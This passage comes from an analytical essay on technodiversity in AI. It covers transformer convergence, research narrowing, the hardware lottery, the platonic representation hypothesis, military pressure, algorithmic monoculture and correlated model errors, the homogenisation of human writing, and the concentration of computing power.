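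Copying explains much of this similarity. ByteByteGo's *The Architecture Behind Open-Source LLMs* reports that the Chinese company Moonshot openly based its Kimi K2 model on DeepSeek's architecture. Zhipu, another Chinese company, adopted DeepSeek's method of restricting attention to only some of the earlier text. Researchers in both countries also read the same papers and have mostly developed their methods on the same kinds of chips. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence of necessity than agreement among independent teams would be.

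Still, thousands of researchers have had nine years to replace the transformer, and none has, even though a better design could save a lot of money on computing. This is moderate evidence that the transformer is a very good design for the chips and data people now have.

The most widely used alternatives to the transformer change only part of it. Ordinary attention compares each piece of text with all the earlier ones, which takes about 500,000 comparisons for 1,000 pieces and about 50 million for 10,000. "Linear" attention keeps a running summary of fixed size, so ten times as much text takes only about ten times as much work. But the summary can lose details, so developers often build hybrids that use both kinds of attention. Solar Open 2, a Korean model from 2026, has one layer of ordinary attention for every three layers of a linear kind that Moonshot developed. Trilogy AI's *The Resurgence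 of US Open LLMs* describes hybrid designs as a bet shared by four American developers in late 2025, including IBM and Nvidia.

*Beyond Standard LLMs*, also by Raschka, describes more distant alternatives. Text diffusion models start with scrambled or missing text and repair many parts of it at once, rather than writing from left to right. Code world models learn to predict what a program will do when it runs. However, the largest and most capable open-weight models Raschka discusses are all transformers that write one piece of text at a time.

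By September 2026, Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery* listed 102 models. Many of them differ only in details, so although their variety is high, their disparity in Stirling's sense is much lower than one might expect from the count.

Competition gives developers a reason to stay with what works. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) calculated that on 3 December the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the best proprietary models and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. A company that spent a year on an unproven architecture could easily fall behind several rivals before it knew whether the architecture was any good.

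### Whether AI research has narrowed

Researchers could keep working on other designs even if companies do not sell them. Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos (2022), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, tested whether they do. They picked out the articles about AI from 1.84 million posted on the website arXiv by August 2020. A program grouped words that tended to appear together in the abstracts into 750 topics. The researchers removed 193 topics that were too general or too hard to interpret, and measured the diversity of the rest in three ways.

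One measure captured how evenly research was spread over the topics. Stirling's measure also accounts for how different the topics are. Both rose strongly after 2012 and then stagnated from 2017. The third measure added up the differences between topics, regardless of each topic's popularity. Its results were less consistent, with earlier growth and sometimes a drop in 2020. "Stagnation" therefore describes the trend up to 2020 more accurately than "narrowing".

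Klinger and colleagues found clearer differences between companies and other institutions. In repeated samples of 1,000 articles from each group, company research was less diverse on all three measures. Companies worked more on language, computer vision, advertising and the chips for deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. They worked less on health, ethics and methods outside deep learning. Articles with a company author averaged 26 citations, about twice as many as the others. Some of the most prestigious American universities, including MIT and Stanford, also had narrow research profiles and often worked with companies.

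These results do not show that companies made the whole field narrower. Companies may choose topics that are already popular, although their articles still got more citations after Klinger and colleagues adjusted for topic. A method's share of papers can also fall while its use grows. If it accounts for 100 of 1,000 papers one year and 500 of 50,000 some years later, its share has dropped from 10% to 1%, but five times as many papers use it.

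Later studies point more clearly towards concentration. *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (2026) covers 7.18 million papers from 1990 to 2025. AI's share of computer science publications grew from 40% in 2017 to over 55% in 2025, while research on computer systems and theory lost ground. Researchers switched fields about 919,000 times, and 54% of those moves were into AI. These figures show that AI is crowding out other computer science, but they don't show whether AI itself has become less varied.

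*The AI research space shapes country academic performance* (2026) divides AI research into 150 topics and finds that their shares became more equal until about 2012 and more unequal afterwards. This contradicts Klinger and colleagues' findings for the years just after 2012, probably because the two studies used different papers and topics. Neither study found growing diversity in the last years it covered. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) also found that computer science papers became more alike as researchers concentrated on deep learning and generative AI, while the diversity of topics in physics and mathematics hardly changed.

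Researchers may have concentrated on deep learning because it works better than the alternatives, or because it offers more jobs and citations. Counting papers cannot distinguish between these explanations.

### The hardware lottery

In 2020 the computer scientist Sara Hooker proposed a further explanation, the "hardware lottery". Klinger and colleagues summarise it as the claim that an idea succeeds partly because suitable chips, software and data happen to be available. Researchers had introduced many of the main ideas of deep learning between the 1950s and the 1980s, but could not use them on a large scale until the 2010s. The chips that made this possible were originally made for video games. They perform the same simple calculation for many points on the screen at once, and neural networks also need huge numbers of simple calculations at once.

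After deep learning won, companies collected more data for it and designed chips around it, which made the alternatives look worse. Suppose a new method needs half as many calculations as a transformer, but today's chips perform them at a tenth of the speed. It would take five times as long to train, and most researchers would reasonably give up on it. On a chip designed for it, the new method might take half as long as the transformer.

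The history of deep learning shows that a good idea can look useless for decades. This weakens the argument that the transformer must be the best design because it won. The transformer also won on chips that suited it, and people chose to build those chips. Still, the late success of deep learning does not show that many other neglected ideas are good, since most of them may have failed on their merits.

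### The platonic representation hypothesis

There might be a deeper reason for convergence. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the platonic representation hypothesis, named after Plato's idea of a reality behind appearances. A neural network turns each image or sentence into a long list of numbers, called its representation, which is like a position on a map with many dimensions. They suggested that as models get better, their maps become more alike, even if the models have different architectures or learn from different material, such as images and text. They thought the maps might be converging on a single statistical picture of the world.

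One way to test whether models converge as they get larger is to compare which items they place close together. Suppose we take the ten photographs that each of two models places closest to a photograph of a wolf. If six are the same, the overlap is 60%. Researchers repeat this for many photographs and check whether the average overlap rises with the size of the models. Other measures compare how the two models arrange all the items, including the distances between those that are far apart.

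In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger and colleagues (2026) argued for a more modest "Aristotelian" version of the hypothesis. A model's size can raise its similarity scores even without real agreement. To measure how much similarity arises by chance, they shuffled the items, so that one model's representation of a wolf might be compared with another's representation of a teapot. As *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) explains, most of the growing similarity in overall shape disappeared after this correction, but the growing overlap between neighbours remained. Larger models were more alike in which items they represented as close together, but not in how close those items were.

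Even the overlap between neighbours depends on the test, and it falls sharply when researchers use a much larger collection of photographs. Some took this to mean that models share only a coarse picture of the world. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, attribute at least part of the fall to the fixed length of the neighbour lists. In a small collection, the ten photographs closest to the wolf may include several dogs. In a huge one, they may all be wolves, and two models can easily disagree about which wolves are most alike.

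Part of the likeness may also come from shared architecture. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models on a scale where 1 means identical. Untrained models, with random parameters, scored 0.864 and trained models scored 0.612, so training made the models less alike on this measure. However, Gröger and colleagues found this and other overall measures misleading without a correction, so the exact figures may not mean much. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) also found, on one of two measures, that models with similar architectures were more alike, but it tested only four models, so this evidence is weak.

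The tests support a limited version of the hypothesis, that capable models increasingly agree about which things are similar. It is still unclear what they are converging on, because models that learn from the same websites might share their writers' habits rather than an accurate picture of the world. A better test would use models trained on texts with as little in common as possible.

Even if the full hypothesis were true, technodiversity would be possible, because the hypothesis allows for many designs that end up with similar representations. It would weaken one reason for wanting different designs, because backup models with nearly the same representations might make the same mistakes. But models with similar representations could still serve different purposes. Two models could both place bathua close to spinach, while one helps an agronomist remove it from a wheat field and the other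 helps a villager find it for dinner.

### Military competition

The hardest objection to technodiversity is that a community that chooses its own technology may lose its freedom to a neighbour with better weapons. Hui raises this objection himself in section 31 of *Machine and Sovereignty*, where he asks whether a locality that wants its own technology must also develop military technology "not to be defeated". He compares such a locality to a revolution that its neighbours crush, as the French army crushed the Paris Commune of 1871 with Bismarck's help. Earlier in the chapter, he accepts that nineteenth-century East Asian countries would have faced defeat and colonisation if they had not imported technology.

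Hui replies that if people keep thinking this way, they will not be able to imagine any future except humanity's self-destruction. People can adopt technologies, so they should also be able to renounce some of them. He adds that a healthy relationship with the natural world requires giving up militarism. As an alternative to military competition, he cites Kant's hope that trade would make countries depend on one another and so restrain themselves.

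This is a good reason to want the competition to end, but it does not answer the objection. Everyone might be safer if all countries gave up a weapon, but each might still be afraid to go first because it cannot control what its neighbours build. Hui's appeal to trade is also surprising, since he objects to Kant that trade brought war to Asia.

Renunciation sometimes works. Costa Rica abolished its army in 1948 and has remained independent, but it belongs to a defence treaty whose other members kept their armies. Agreements between rivals are harder. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention against biological weapons and then secretly ran a large programme to make them. Hui's reply would be stronger if he explained how countries could check that others kept their promises, and what would protect a small community in the meantime.

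The objection also has limits, because a country needs effective weapons to defend itself, but they don't have to be the same as its enemy's, and it may benefit from having different ones. Cappiello reports that the Soviet military opposed copying foreign computers because it considered them a security risk, and as a result military and civilian computing diverged. In that case, military rivalry helped preserve a separate line of design.

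Military needs also have little effect on many technologies. A country can buy the same missiles as its neighbours and still have its own medicine, farms and social networks. But modern armies depend on industry, and industry depends on chips, engineers and tax revenue, so the pressure to converge spreads well beyond weapons. It may spread especially far with AI, because the same base model can help a hospital write letters and an army plan attacks.

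Military competition lies somewhere between necessity and choice. Countries are not required by any law of nature to build the same systems, but none can safely end the competition alone. This limits what a single village or city can achieve by developing its own technology, however good that technology is.

### A fair test of the alternatives

The dispute about AI architectures is the easiest part of the question to settle by experiment. Several teams could each develop a different architecture with the same data, the same computing budget and equally skilled engineers. They would need enough time to refine their designs, because developers have been improving the transformer for years.

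Each team should also build its system at several sizes. Suppose a new design makes 20% more errors than a transformer at the smallest size, 10% more at ten times that size and 5% more at a hundred times. The design would lose every comparison but would be catching up, which a test at only one size would not show.

Equal spending on today's chips would favour the transformer. The organisers could partly correct for this by reporting the number of calculations as well as the time and energy each system used. If a design needed fewer calculations than the transformer but more time, engineers could estimate how well it would perform on a chip made for it. The estimate would be uncertain, but much cheaper than building the chip.

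The teams would also need more than one standard of success, because a single score for general ability would only show which design is best for what the large companies already want. Klinger and colleagues mention new benchmarks that capture the strengths of alternative designs as one option, though they say there is too little evidence to recommend any policy confidently. Such benchmarks could test whether a system can learn a language from a hundred hours of recordings, run on a cheap phone or give reasons that a doctor can check.

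Public research budgets are small compared with those of the large technology companies, as Klinger and colleagues point out, so a public programme could probably afford only small and medium-sized models. The companies could add larger ones, but they have little reason to support a design that would make their investments less valuable.

If the transformer outperformed other architectures at every size and by every standard, supporters of technodiversity would do better to fund new purposes for it than new architectures. If other designs came close, or did better on some tasks, then money and habit would explain much of today's uniformity, and funders could change it. Such an experiment would not remove the military pressure. Rival countries would still have to agree on what to give up and let inspectors check that they had.

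## How alike today's AI systems are, and what it costs

The dominance of the transformer would matter less if models from different developers gave different answers. Researchers have tested this in several ways, and their results partly conflict. They call wide reliance on one algorithm, or on very similar ones, algorithmic monoculture. It can do harm even if the algorithm never breaks down.

### Two firms with the same software

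*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed mathematically that employers who all adopt a more accurate tool can end up with worse employees. A simplified version of the model has two firms and three applicants, Ana, Ben and Carl, who are worth 10, 5 and 0 to whichever firm hires them. The firms draw lots to decide who hires first, and each hires the applicant it ranks highest among those still available. A recruiter usually ranks the three correctly but puts Ana last 30% of the time. A software product makes the same mistake only 10% of the time.

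If each firm relies on its own recruiter, the firms lose Ana only when both recruiters misjudge her, which happens 9% of the time if the recruiters judge independently. The firms then hire Ben and Carl, and their hires total 5 instead of 15, so the average total is 14.1. If both firms buy the software, they get the same list and lose Ana 10% of the time, so the average total is 14.0.

Neither firm has a reason to keep its recruiter, however. The table gives the average value of a firm's own hire.

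| | The other firm uses a recruiter | The other firm uses the software |
|---|---|---|
| **This firm uses a recruiter** | 7.05 | 6.85 |
| **This firm uses the software** | 7.85 | 7.00 |

Each firm makes better hires if it buys the software, whatever the other firm does. But when both buy it, each gets 7.00, down from the 7.05 it started with. The highest combined total, 14.7, comes when only one firm buys the software, and the firm that keeps its recruiter gets the worse hires.

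The losses in Kleinberg and Raghavan's own examples are also small. In one, the firms' hires are worth about 4% less, and in another, with three firms, the average value of a hire falls from 0.552 to 0.551. The result also depends on what kind of errors evaluators make. Under one common statistical model of ranking errors, sharing an algorithm makes no difference, and in some cases a firm does better with the same algorithm as its competitor. The problem also disappears if the software is much more accurate. If it misjudged Ana only 5% of the time, the firms would do better sharing it than using two independent recruiters. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) concludes that monoculture does not seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare in the kind of hiring market it models.

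Other critics worry more about the applicants, because if employers share software, someone it ranks low could be rejected everywhere. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, answer that the number of jobs stays the same, so the same number of people go without one. With two jobs, three applicants and random rankings, each applicant has a one in three chance of being left out, whether or not the firms share a ranking. This is correct for a single round of hiring, but over several years shared software could leave out the same people every time, while different software would spread the rejections among more people.

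In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used real CVs and job descriptions to simulate how firms choose whom to interview. Each firm interviewed the quarter of applicants it ranked highest. If 20 firms had ranked people at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would have got no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Comparing this with random ranking overstates the effect of the models' similarity, since 20 competent recruiters would also agree that some people were unsuitable. Still, applying to 20 firms gave applicants far fewer than 20 separate chances.

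Hedden and Raghavan take more seriously another objection, that a single algorithm wastes information. Several algorithms can correct one another's mistakes, and some may select an unusual candidate despite the risk. A shared tool that combined many algorithms could do the same, but Hedden and Raghavan are unsure whether anyone could build one in practice.

### The same wrong answers

Kim and colleagues looked at questions that two models both got wrong, since agreeing on a correct answer is not a problem. In one dataset, 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. In a second dataset, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figure was 42%, compared with about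 13% by chance.

Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, as did models with the same architecture. Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between a Google model and one from the company Writer, yet the two gave the same wrong answer in 99.87% of the cases where both were wrong. A customer who bought one as a backup for the other would have got almost no protection from it.

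Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity with an adjustment for accuracy. Suppose two models each answer 90% of questions correctly and make mistakes independently. Both are right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so their results match 82% of the time by chance. A standard measure compares this expected figure with the observed one:

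κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

If the two models' results actually match on 91% of questions, κ is 0.09 divided by 0.18, or 0.5. A score of 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, and 1 means complete agreement. Goel and colleagues' version also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for each model's confidence. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared models from different developers within each group. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes.

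Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, object that such measures don't account for how difficult each question is. Knight and Leveson's students had made the same mistakes on hard cases without ever meeting, and a tempting wrong option can likewise mislead models that have nothing else in common. When Jo and colleagues adjusted for each question's estimated difficulty, most of the extra agreement disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative.

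But they also showed that this correction can hide real similarity. If the data contain only OpenAI's models, a mistake they all share makes the question look hard, so monoculture is hardest to detect when nearly every model is part of it. The similarity among OpenAI's models became visible when Jo and colleagues added other developers' models, which got some of those questions right.

This dispute matters less to someone who needs a backup than to someone trying to fix the models. If a hospital's two models both misread a difficult scan, the second has failed as a backup, whatever the reason. But the reason affects what the hospital should do next. If the models share a flaw in their training data, a third model with different data might help. If the scan is hard for everyone, the hospital needs a better scan or a specialist.

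Copies of a single model provide even less of a second opinion. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten copies of one model bet on the answers to 50 questions. Across the models tested, the average correlation between two copies' errors, ρ, was 0.68. The number of independent forecasters that N such copies are worth is

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

which for ten copies is 10 / 7.1, or about 1.4. The market of ten was right 67.6% of the time, slightly less often than a single copy working alone.

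Models from different companies can still differ a good deal on some tasks. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) compared how models from several companies score the same texts. New models from OpenAI and Google gave scores that correlated at 0.92 on one task but only 0.61 on another. A second model would have added little on the first task but would have been a useful check on the second.

Checking one model's answer with another may help least on subjects about which little is written. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) analysed 12,000 answers from four models about 300 writing systems. The models tended to make the same mistakes, both attributing features to scripts that lacked them and denying features that scripts had. Someone who checked one model's answer about a little-known script with another model could easily have had a mistake confirmed.

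### When one model marks another's work

Developers increasingly use one model to judge another's answers, since human judging is slow and expensive. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the written answers of 39 others without an answer key. The more similar a model was to its judge, the higher it scored, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this correlation arose because a model that resembles a good judge is probably good itself. After the researchers allowed for accuracy, the correlation fell to between 0.35 and 0.65.

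In one case, a large model from the Chinese company Alibaba marked 71% of a smaller Alibaba model's answers as correct, although the smaller model had scored only 41% on multiple-choice versions of the questions. It marked 67% of a Meta model's answers as correct, compared with a multiple-choice score of 51%. Kim and colleagues explain that a judge model marks a wrong answer as right when it would give that answer itself, so it overrates models that make the same mistakes. Choosing a judge from another company therefore reduces the bias but may not remove it, and they recommend checking each judge against questions with known answers.

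Differences between models can also help in training. Goel and colleagues trained larger models on answers written by smaller ones. The larger model improved more when the two started with different strengths, probably because it had more to learn from the smaller one. These are correlations, and nobody has yet shown what happens if a developer makes a model less similar to others while keeping everything else the same.

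### Questions with many good answers

Many chatbot requests have no single correct answer, which makes variety in the answers more valuable. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave more than 70 models 100 such requests, based on real user queries, and collected 50 answers to each request from each model. They measured how similar the answers' numerical representations were, with 1 as the maximum. In 79% of cases, a single model's answers to a request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models averaged between 0.71 and 0.82, and sometimes shared whole phrases. Asked to describe a range of iPhone cases, a Chinese model and an American model both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our".

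In the study's best-known example, 25 models answered a request for a metaphor about time. In a two-dimensional plot of their answers, a large group compared time to a river and a smaller group compared it to a weaver.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, found several weaknesses in this evidence. Jiang and colleagues had noted that answers to unrelated requests score only 0.1 to 0.2 for similarity, but any two answers to the same request will share a topic and a format. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore compared answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request. Between 20% and 32% of those pairs still scored above 0.8, compared with 61% of all pairs in one of Jiang and colleagues' tests. Much, but not all, of the measured similarity therefore comes from answering the same question.

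Schaeffer and colleagues also reread 2,150 of the original metaphors. Rivers appeared in 90% of them and weaving in only 3%, so the two groups in the plot were misleading, though the answers were no less repetitive. The most serious gap is that nobody had asked people the same question. Writers have compared time to a river since antiquity, and people's answers might not be much more original. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect a human sample online but abandoned it because they suspected AI had written most of the replies.

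Parikh (*The One-Word Census*, 2026) avoided the problem of measuring similarity by asking for single words. He gave 105 models 96 requests, eight times each. When asked to "Name a tree", the models answered "oak" 95% of the time. For 28 of the 96 requests, one word made up at least 80% of the answers. When asked to pick a word, the models chose "serendipity" 46% of the time.

For 20 categories, Parikh compared these answers with lists that American students had written about 20 years earlier. On average, the most popular answer made up 69% of the models' replies, but only 36% of the students' first answers. Only 31% of the students had begun with "oak". The students were more uniform than the models in naming a country, because two thirds of them put the United States first. The models almost never did, and mostly chose Japan, France or Canada. People from elsewhere would presumably have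 named their own countries, so a worldwide sample would have been far more varied than either group.

It does no harm if every chatbot names an oak first. The same tendency could matter to carmakers, since "Toyota" made up 94% of the answers in its category. A new carmaker would struggle to win customers who ask a chatbot which car to consider, and its chances would hardly improve if they asked a second one.

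*Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (Nakayashiki and Watanabe, 2026) compares 18 models with readers who had not been recruited for a study. The readers had marked passages in 120 documents on a text-highlighting website for their own reasons. The researchers asked the models to rank the sentences in the same documents by importance. In a typical document, where each reader or model chose 14 sentences out of 70, two readers had about 4 in common, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 had nearly 9.

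Some of the overlap is due to the position and length of the sentences. After allowing for this, two readers shared 0.6 more sentences than expected, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 shared 2.8 more. These two models were unusually similar, and a typical pair of models shared about 1.3 more. A stricter comparison halved the gap between this pair and the readers.

Nakayashiki and Watanabe regard the readers' freedom as an advantage of their study, because instructions make people more alike. But it also means that they compared readers who had many purposes with models that were all given the same task. A student revising for an exam and a lawyer looking for a quotation would highlight different sentences even if they agreed about which were important. The models might have differed more if each had received a different reader's task.

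### Whether better models are more alike

Most of the evidence suggests that AI models are becoming more alike. Kim and colleagues and Goel and colleagues both found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes, though the models they tested date from mid-2025 or earlier. In a newer study by Nakayashiki and Watanabe, pairs of 2026 models were about three times as alike as pairs from 2024, while the smallest models were no more alike than human readers. Newer models also agreed more with the readers, but only about as much as the readers agreed with one another.

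Parikh found a less regular pattern. Successive GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen models gave more conventional answers, but several of the newest Claude models gave less conventional ones. Among models of similar size, he found no clear trend. The most unusual answers came from models, such as Phi-4, whose developers had done little further training on the base model or had tuned it to adopt a persona. Much of that originality came from sampling less likely words, and most of these models became far more conventional when they had to give their most likely answer.

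Models that grow more alike do not necessarily fail together more often. If two weak models each get 40% of questions wrong, independently, both are wrong 16% of the time. If two much better models each get 5% wrong and always make the same mistakes, both are wrong only 5% of the time. People would be better off with the second pair, although either of those models alone would work as well and cost less. The danger is that people will trust the better models more and stop looking for the 5% of answers that are wrong.

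### What happens to people's writing and ideas

A tool can improve every individual's work and still make the work as a whole less varied. *The convergence paradox* points out that homogenisation is a property of a collection of texts, not of anyone's mind. If 30 pupils each receive the same brilliant idea for a story, each may write a better story than usual, but their teacher will read 30 stories based on the same idea.

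In a 2024 experiment by Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser, readers found stories more creative when the writers had received ideas from an AI model, but those stories were also more similar to one another. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) lists related findings, including one that AI suggestions push culturally distinctive writing towards the styles the model represents most strongly. In a study of college admissions essays summarised in *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026), each further essay by a person added more new ideas to the collection than each further essay by GPT-4.

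Traces of AI also appear outside the laboratory, in published science. *Who Accommodates Whom?* cites research finding that, by early 2024, up to 17.5% of computer science abstracts showed signs of AI editing, and some words typical of AI writing, such as "delves", had become up to 28 times as common as expected in biomedical abstracts. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) describes another study, which found that AI helped individual scientists publish more and receive more citations, while the range of topics scientists studied shrank.

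Other studies found no such narrowing, or found the reverse. Vishakh Padmakumar and He He had people write essays with the base model GPT-3 or with InstructGPT, a version trained further on human feedback. Only InstructGPT made the essays more alike. Joshua Ashkinaze and colleagues showed more than 800 people examples of creative ideas and asked them to add their own. When many of the examples came from ChatGPT, the group's ideas became more diverse, though not better. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) cites a study of 880,000 texts that found more uniform writing but no change in the core content.

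There is less evidence about opinions. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025), a review of the research, cites an experiment by Maurice Jakesch and colleagues in which a writing assistant favoured one side of a debate about social media. The assistant influenced what people wrote and what they said they believed afterwards. The experiment shows that an assistant can change opinions, but not that ordinary assistants are making them uniform. That would happen only if most people used assistants with the same leanings and kept the opinions they picked up.

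The evidence is therefore strongest for style, fairly good for ideas and weak for opinions. Laboratory experiments may exaggerate the effect on ideas, because everyone in them does the same task, usually with the same model. Outside the laboratory, people ask about subjects that no model would suggest to everybody, such as their own grandmother or village. But experiments that last an hour can miss habits that take years to form.

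### Where the likeness comes from

Models are alike partly because many developers train them on much the same websites and books, but models do not just repeat the most frequent word. "Potato" is more common in ordinary text than "carrot", yet when Parikh asked for a vegetable, 92% of the models' answers were "carrot" and almost none were "potato".

Some of the similarity could come from the further training a base model receives. In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) tested open models after each stage of this training. The answers were already very similar after the first stage, supervised fine-tuning on sample answers. Later stages, including training on preferences between answers, made only a modest difference.

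To find out whether the sample answers were responsible, Fortier and colleagues trained a base model on about a thousand of them. One set included a metaphor that compared time to a sandwich. The model still compared time to a river in 48% of its metaphors about time, although none of the sample answers did. It learned the sandwich metaphor only after being trained on it five to seven times. Sample answers could easily strengthen a preference that the base model already had, but could hardly create a new one. Parikh's results fit this explanation. Before any fine-tuning, the base models he tested ranked the most popular answer first in 56% to 68% of the categories, compared with 17% by chance.

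Researchers disagree more about preference training. *Helpful, harmless, honest?* argues that it makes models more predictable and favours the values and language of the social groups that design them. Preference training could also reward blandness, since an answer that half the raters love and half hate scores no better on average than one everyone finds acceptable. Fortier and colleagues' results suggest that it does little to make open-ended answers more alike, whereas *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* attributes correlated forecasts to it. Both could be right, since they measured different things.

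Models also learn from one another's output, because developers deliberately train on it and because it now fills much of the web. As Schmer-Galunder notes, researchers have shown that repeated training on such output leads to "model collapse", in which models gradually lose the less common parts of the original data. If an expression appears in one of every thousand texts, a random sample of a thousand texts has about a 37% chance of missing it. A model trained only on a sample without the expression could not learn it, and later models could not learn it from that model's output. Adding human writing at each step reduces the loss.

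Developers' choices still make a large difference. Parikh compared two DeepSeek models that share a base model and differ only in their later training. By his measure, the first model's answers were typically only about a third as common among the other models he tested as the second's were. Companies that build on the same base model can therefore sell different products.

### Remedies

The easiest remedies change how people use a finished model. Jiang and colleagues tried min-p sampling, which adjusts how freely a model chooses less likely words, but most pairs of answers remained very similar. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that there was no good evidence that min-p increases variety, so its failure is little evidence against other methods. They instead reworded the request, for example by telling the model that it was a poet who avoided clichés. Among the answers that could be classified,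 the share with the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%. The number of different ideas rose only from about 3.3 to 4.0, which may have been due to chance.

Asking for something unusual similarly adds only limited variety. When Parikh asked 44 models for an unusual fruit, they named 12 different fruits, three times as many as when he asked for any fruit, but 44% of the answers were durian and 34% were rambutan. Turning off the models' step-by-step reasoning also made their answers less conventional, though few people would want to do that on a hard problem.

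Training offers stronger remedies in principle. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) notes that many tasks have several equally accurate models that give different answers about the same individual. A lender could choose two whose mistakes overlap as little as possible, instead of buying the two best-known brands. For open-ended writing, Fortier and colleagues' experiment suggests that a few more varied sample answers will not be enough, and that developers may have to change how they train the base model.

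People can also wait before asking a model for help. According to research cited in *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026), groups keep more original ideas if they think on their own first. This is free and works with any model, but it requires patience.

A model can give more varied answers and still serve the same purpose. A chatbot that offers ten metaphors instead of one still serves a single user who wants a good sentence quickly. A school could use the same model to build a writing tool that tracks what a class of 30 has already written and steers each pupil towards something nobody else has tried. The school would judge the tool by the range of the 30 stories, even if some were worse than the chatbot's.

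## Whether spreading control of AI reduces danger or adds to it

Spreading control of the most powerful AI systems reduces the danger that one company or government could misuse them without anyone else being able to stop it. But it also increases the number of groups that could misuse their systems or lose control of them. Making the systems less alike would not remove either danger.

### Who controls advanced AI at the end of 2026

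Three American companies, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, make the most capable AI models. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power the leading developers use, measured in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had access to about 1.7 million, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI laboratory 1 million and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI 0.6 million. The estimates are rough, and DeepMind's true figure could be from 1 million to 2.5 million.

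No developer dominates by this measure, but OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their computing power. Epoch AI calculated that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone holds about a quarter of the AI computing power sold since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* About three quarters of Google's share comes from chips it designed itself, while the other large cloud companies rely mostly on Nvidia chips. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures both Google's chips and Nvidia's.

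Most of the largest AI data centres are in the United States. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports, from Epoch AI's figures, that more than 60 very large AI data centres were in operation or under construction worldwide in July 2026, and that only three of the top 60 were in China. These sites account for only about 27% of the world's AI computing power, so most of it is in smaller sites.

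A newcomer would need a great deal of money to catch up. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*.

These companies have different kinds of control. A developer decides how its model behaves and who may use it, a cloud company could cut off a developer, and a chipmaker chooses whom to supply first. The US government can ban chip exports. Far more people can run an advanced model than can train one, because the best open-weight models are only about three months behind the best private ones. ICI Berlin noted in its symposium programme that projects trying to build a different kind of AI from scratch face a shortage of computing power.

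### The case for spreading control

In *How AI Fails Us* (2021), Divya Siddarth, Daron Acemoglu, Glen Weyl and colleagues criticised the goal that guides most AI research, an autonomous machine that matches or beats people at everything. They thought this goal treats intelligence as something an individual has alone, although people achieve most things by cooperating. They also thought it rewards developers for building machines that imitate workers instead of helping them, and leaves decisions to a small group of engineers. They pointed to alternatives that help people do things together, such as the personal computer, Wikipedia and Taiwan's online consultations.

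The paper also called the dominant goal unproductive, a claim that is less convincing now that autonomous systems do a lot of useful work. But the paper's argument about power gets stronger as the systems improve, because a company whose machines can replace most workers has far more power than one that sells a mediocre chatbot.

Weyl and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, developed the alternative in *Plurality* (2024), a book they wrote with many online contributors. They want technology that helps people cooperate across social differences. One of their examples is Polis, a website that Taiwanese organisers used in 2015 to discuss how to regulate Uber. Participants wrote short statements and voted "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on each other's. They could not reply to one another, so they had little reason to start arguments. The software grouped people who voted alike and searched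 for statements that every group supported.

Suppose 800 passengers and 200 taxi drivers take part. A statement that all the passengers and none of the drivers support would get 80% in an ordinary poll. Polis would rank it below a statement that 70% of each group supports. In the Uber discussion, participants came to agree on demands such as proper insurance for passengers, and the government used the results when it wrote the new rules.

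Polis partly addresses Hui's complaint that voters can only choose between options others have written. It also shows that ordinary people can help set the rules for a technology. But the participants did not gain control of Uber's software, and the government could have ignored them. A similar consultation about AI would have the same weakness unless someone could enforce its result on the developers.

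In his essay *My techno-optimism* (2023), Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposed "defensive acceleration", or d/acc: deliberately speeding up technologies that make defence easier than attack. His examples include air filters that remove viruses, software that a computer can prove free of certain flaws, and tools that help readers judge whether a claim is true. If people can protect themselves easily, they have less need for a powerful ruler to do it.

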